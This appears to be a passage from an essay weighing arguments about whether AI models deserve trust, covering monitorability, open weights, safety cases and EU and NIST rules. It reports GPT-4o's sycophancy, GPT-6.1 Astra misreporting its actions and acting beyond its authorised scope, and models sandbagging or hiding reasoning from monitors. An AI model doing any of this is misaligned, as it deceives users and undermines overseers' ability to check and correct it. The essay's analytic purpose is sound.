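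Nanda's own research has since become more modest. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he described his team's move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards methods they can check on tasks with measurable results. He said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

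### Visible reasoning and open weights

Like the argument based on the proposed scan, two shorter arguments for deployment start from something people can inspect. A model may write out its reasoning, or its developer may publish its weights (parameters).

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes an industry-wide plan under which developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate at each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI wants the first check to cover monitorability, or how well people can monitor a model's visible reasoning and behaviour. It leaves open where the threshold lies and how a developer would pass.

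Models often omit things that influenced their answers, so a model's written reasoning can be easy to read without revealing the process behind it. An argument based on monitorability is therefore more careful than "it shows its reasoning, so we can trust it". It relies on how often a monitor catches misconduct that developers know has taken place, which they can measure. They have to measure this on the finished model, since later training could teach it to stop mentioning what the monitor looks for.

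Nanda gives a reason to expect monitoring a model's written reasoning to work best where it matters most. When a task is near the limit of a model's ability, the model probably needs to write down intermediate steps, much as people need paper for long division. If so, a monitor has a good chance of noticing a model that plans to break into a bank, but a worse chance of noticing one that falsely tells a customer a refund has gone through, because that takes no planning. Some researchers expect future models to reason in a form that people can't read, in which case good results today would be weak evidence about them.

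Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made the best-known argument from open weights in a 2024 letter about the company's Llama models. He wrote that open-source AI should be less likely to cause unintended harm because it is more transparent and many people can scrutinise it, and he pointed to the security record of open-source software.

Publishing weights helps researchers, and much of the work on hidden behaviours and unfaithful reasoning would have been impossible without models that anyone can download and alter. But only people with the right skill and equipment can study a file of billions of numbers, and even they can't read it as a programmer reads source code. The argument that public weights make a model trustworthy assumes that because people could examine the model, they have done so and found it sound. It needs evidence that competent people examined the version now in use, and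 a record of what they looked for and what was done about the faults they found. The comparison with software is weakest on fixing faults, because a programmer who finds a bug can usually see which line to change, while someone who finds unwanted behaviour in a model may have to retrain it without knowing whether that will work.

Openness can also make a system less safe for other people. Amodei notes that anyone who has a model's weights can strip away its guardrails. A developer's tests of an open model are therefore evidence about the version it released, but a stranger may be running a modified version within a week. The relevant test would use a copy whose safeguards someone had seriously tried to remove.

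### Passed tests and satisfied users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. According to the company, its automatic evaluations looked good and the small number of users who tried the update in a comparison seemed to like it, but a few expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against those results and released the update, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. The company later wrote that releasing it had been the wrong call.

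Both arguments for release failed because their evidence could not rule out flattery. None of the pre-release evaluations measured it, so anyone who argued "It passed our tests" was mistaking reliability on the tested qualities for reliability in general. The users' approval was misleading because flattery is a fault that people enjoy, and they might have liked the update more if it had flattered them more.

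Users' trust in an AI system does not by itself show that the system deserves it. Their trust is evidence of trustworthiness only if it would have been lower had the system been worse. It might be good evidence about a navigation app, because users find out every day whether they arrived, but it is poor evidence about a chatbot's legal advice, because users may not discover for years that the advice was bad. To show that the system deserves trust, the developer would need a record of how things turned out for users, rather than their opinions.

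The expert testers had no measurements, but they had used many models and noticed a difference. OpenAI could have treated their unease as a reason to look for a missing test, and delayed deployment until it had data on what worried them. It could have done this without trusting their judgement over the data.

In September 2026, OpenAI argued more carefully for deploying GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* states that the model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that the release needed stronger safeguards.

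Tests are far better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than at ruling it out. A model that breaks into a well-protected system clearly has the ability to do so, but one that fails may lack the ability, may have been given poor tools, or may have underperformed deliberately. Developers face the same problem when they try to show that their safeguards work. One successful attack proves that there is a hole, but even after a thousand failed attacks, someone might succeed with a method the testers never tried. A developer that says its safeguards passed testing should therefore report who attacked them, for how long and with what help, as well as the number of attacks.

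### Nobody understands it, so nobody should use it

The opposite argument is that people shouldn't trust AI systems because they are opaque. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, says that nobody knows much about how AI systems think, yet they are on course to advise governments and even run military equipment without a human operator. He concludes that people cannot tell which models, if any, deserve that much power.

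Wiblin's conclusion concerns what people can tell about AI systems, and he doesn't call for a ban. "Nobody should use them" follows from his remark only if no other evidence could settle the question and doing without the system is safer. Whether these assumptions hold depends on the use. Both are false for a program that sorts holiday photographs, because its mistakes are harmless and easy to see.

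They are much more plausible for Wiblin's own example. An army can't collect a long record of autonomous combat before relying on it. Exercises differ from war, and an enemy will look for the situations in which the system fails, so past averages are a bad guide. Commanders may also have no time to check a decision. The case against autonomous weapons is strong because nearly every substitute for understanding is missing too. Opacity alone would not have been enough, so the same argument doesn't automatically apply to a program that reads scans.

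The second addition can also fail while the first holds. If a remote clinic has no radiologist, the alternative to a poorly understood program may be that no one reads the scans. Anyone who rejects the program still has to compare it with what patients would otherwise get.

### How a safety case exposes missing premises

Most of these arguments sound reasonable because the speaker leaves out a premise and the listener supplies it. Engineers in dangerous industries use a format called a safety case, which makes it harder to leave a premise out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes asking companies that build the most capable models for the same kind of argument. It defines "safe enough" as not posing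 an unacceptable risk, so somebody has to decide what is unacceptable before the argument can begin.

To write a safety case, a developer starts with one claim about one use of a system and divides it into smaller claims until there is evidence for each. Suppose a charity wants an AI agent to pay about 1,000 small invoices a year, and its trustees require that the agent lose no more than $100,000 in a year. There are two ways the charity could support the claim that the agent will stay within that limit.

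The charity could argue that the agent *cannot* lose that much. The agent pays from an account that never holds more than $8,000, and the treasurer tops it up once a month, so the most it could lose in a year is 12 × $8,000 = $96,000. This argument holds only if the agent has no other passwords, has no way to borrow, and cannot talk the treasurer into extra payments.

Or the charity could argue that the agent *will not* lose so much, because it has paid 3,000 test invoices correctly. By the rule of three, it should make no more than about one mistake a year. This argument assumes that the agent will not change and that real invoices will resemble the test ones, including any that fraudsters write to fool it. Writing this down also shows that the tests limit how often the agent errs, but not how much one error could cost.

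The first argument is cruder and much easier to check. It doesn't rely on any claim about the agent's reasoning or honesty, and an accountant could verify it in an afternoon. In the discussion of Nanda's post, one contributor made a related point about AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they may be working against their users. Researchers in that field mostly rely on claims that the AI *can't* do something, because training a model to seem friendly undermines those claims less than claims that it *won't*.

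The two kinds of argument can work together. For a harm that requires the agent's own attempt,

P(serious harm) = P(the agent attempts it) × P(the limits fail, if it does)

Testers can estimate the second factor by instructing a copy of the agent to get past the limits. They don't need to know whether the agent would ever misbehave. If the copy succeeds once in 100 attempts, and there is at most a 1% chance that the agent tries in a given year, the risk for that year is at most one in 10,000. The estimate is too low if the agent would make a cleverer attempt than the copy did, or would wait until the treasurer is on holiday.

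As models improve, it becomes harder to argue that they are safe because they lack the ability to cause harm. OpenAI can't claim that GPT-6 Astra is unable to find and exploit security flaws, so any case for releasing it has to show that the model will refuse harmful requests or that other safeguards will stop the damage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes layers of safeguards. The company keeps models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them when its own staff use them, and adds protections against misuse when the public gets access.

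Companies have begun to adopt the format, at least in name. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes a commitment by Anthropic to develop an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, goes further and says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each advance in capability brings new complexity.

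The most useful of OpenAI's guidelines may be the requirement that someone outside the training team write a dissenting report. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's article for a Chinese financial news site, reports that this person must look for holes in the case and independently estimate the risk, and that the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The company must also have a plan ready for pausing every run that depended on the case if a new security flaw or other discovery later undermines it.

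A safety case can still be wrong. Its author chooses the claims, a developer who wants to release a model will find it easy to believe weak evidence, and the person arguing against the case works for the same company. But a reader who disagrees with a safety case can point to the specific line they dispute, which they can't do if the developer only says "we tested it extensively".

### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

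On the day OpenAI published those guidelines, it confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had been due in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Zeff (2026) writes in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that it was better than the company's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

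Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users the truth about what it had or hadn't done. It also had trouble with what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would continue with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, likewise reports that the model would go beyond the original request without checking back for directions.

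Test results were enough to decide against releasing the model, without an explanation of why it behaved like this. Similar results in its favour would not have been enough to justify releasing it. Suppose, for example, that a company requires a model to misreport its actions in no more than 1 task in 1,000. It tries 1,000 tasks and finds five false reports. A model that only just met the requirement would produce five or more in such a test about once in 270 tries, so the company can be fairly sure that this one fails. If it had found no false reports, 1,000 tasks would still have been too few to conclude that the model met the requirement. By the rule of three, that takes about 3,000 tasks without a false report.

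One serious failing is enough to stop a release, because a release requires the model to be safe enough in all the ways people will use it. If OpenAI was wrong to hold the model back, perhaps because the model misbehaved only when it classified a test as fake, the company lost some months of sales, whereas a mistaken release could have harmed people outside the company who had no say in it.

Jain compared the model with its predecessor. Being worse than a released model is a sensible reason to hold a model back, but the comparison doesn't show that the released one is safe. Keeping a model from the public also leaves any risks that don't come from public use. As Jain told reporters, development must be safe inside the company as well.

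Understanding becomes more valuable when the company wants to repair the fault. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Perhaps the same training caused both, since a model that learns never to give up may also learn not to stop for permission. If so, extra training on honesty might lower the score for deception without weakening the model's drive to finish by any means. The next model would do better on the old tests but fail somewhere else. Researchers could test this by training versions with and without the tasks that reward persistence and comparing how often each acts without authorisation.

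### The EU AI Act and the NIST framework

Lawmakers and standards bodies have to decide whether transparency, accuracy and trustworthiness are one requirement or several. The European Union's AI Act separates them for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Three consecutive articles cover the main technical duties.

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer must also supply instructions that state, among other things, how accurate the system is and when it may create risks. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, override it, stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness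 and cybersecurity throughout the system's life.

Because these requirements are separate, a developer that honestly declares a model's poor accuracy may satisfy Article 13 and still violate Article 15. An accurate model with incomprehensible output may violate Article 13 instead. Article 13 also defines transparency by what a particular group of people can do with the information, so documents that no hospital or bank could use would not satisfy it. But the Act gives no figure for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so someone still has to work out what that means for each use.

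"Transparency" has another meaning elsewhere in the Act. Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. This is useful to know, but people learn nothing from it about how the system works or how often it is right. A company could truthfully say that it meets the Act's transparency obligations when all it has done is tell users that they are dealing with a machine.

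At present, that would be the more likely meaning. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but that a new regulation has postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover start in August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. So no company has to comply with Articles 13 to 15 yet, and a claim to be "AI Act compliant" is, for now, weak evidence about accuracy.

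In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the changes to it are mostly cosmetic, because the delay gives the EU more time but solves little.

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, lists seven groups of characteristics of trustworthy AI. It puts accuracy with validity and reliability, and transparency with accountability. It also distinguishes transparency from explainability and interpretability. Transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability concerns how it happened, and interpretability concerns why it happened and what the output means to the user.

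NIST thus draws finer distinctions than the Act, but its framework is looser. Under the Act, better documentation can't make up for poor accuracy, because each duty applies separately. NIST counts reliability as necessary and warns that addressing the characteristics individually will not make a system trustworthy. But it expects organisations to balance them according to context and sets no minimum for any. A company that publishes a clearer account of its model can therefore say it has improved a recognised characteristic of trustworthy AI. The claim would be true, but a customer could easily take it to mean that the model had become more reliable.

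### The arguments side by side

| Argument | What the premise establishes, if true | What the conclusion requires | Evidence that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows why it acts as it does, so it is unfit for high-stakes work (Amodei) | Opacity | Unpredictability, and no other way to limit harm | Signs that behavioural records mislead for this system, and that outside limits would fail |
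| A scan of its internals found nothing, so release it (a use of Amodei's proposal) | Partial transparency | Trustworthiness | The scan's miss rate in blind trials, and the number of versions that failed it |
| It shows its reasoning, so monitors will catch misconduct (a careless form of OpenAI's monitorability proposal) | A readable text | Faithfulness about the things that matter | How often monitors catch known misconduct by the finished model |
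| It passed our tests, so release it (OpenAI on GPT-4o) | Reliability in what the tests measured | Reliability in use | Tests of the qualities nobody had measured, on cases like those in use |
| Its weights are open, so it is safer (Zuckerberg) | Availability to experts | Scrutiny that found and fixed the faults | Audits of the version in use, and tests after attempts to strip its safeguards |
| Users like or trust it, so it deserves trust (OpenAI on GPT-4o) | An attitude | Trustworthiness | A record of how things turned out for users |
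| Nobody understands it, so nobody should use it (a stronger form of Wiblin's remark) | Opacity | No other evidence, and a safer alternative | A comparison with the alternative, and a reason why tests or records can't settle the matter |
| It failed alignment tests, so do not release it (OpenAI on GPT-6.1 Astra) | Unreliability in tested cases | Too great a risk in use | Little more, unless the failures came from something peculiar to the tests |
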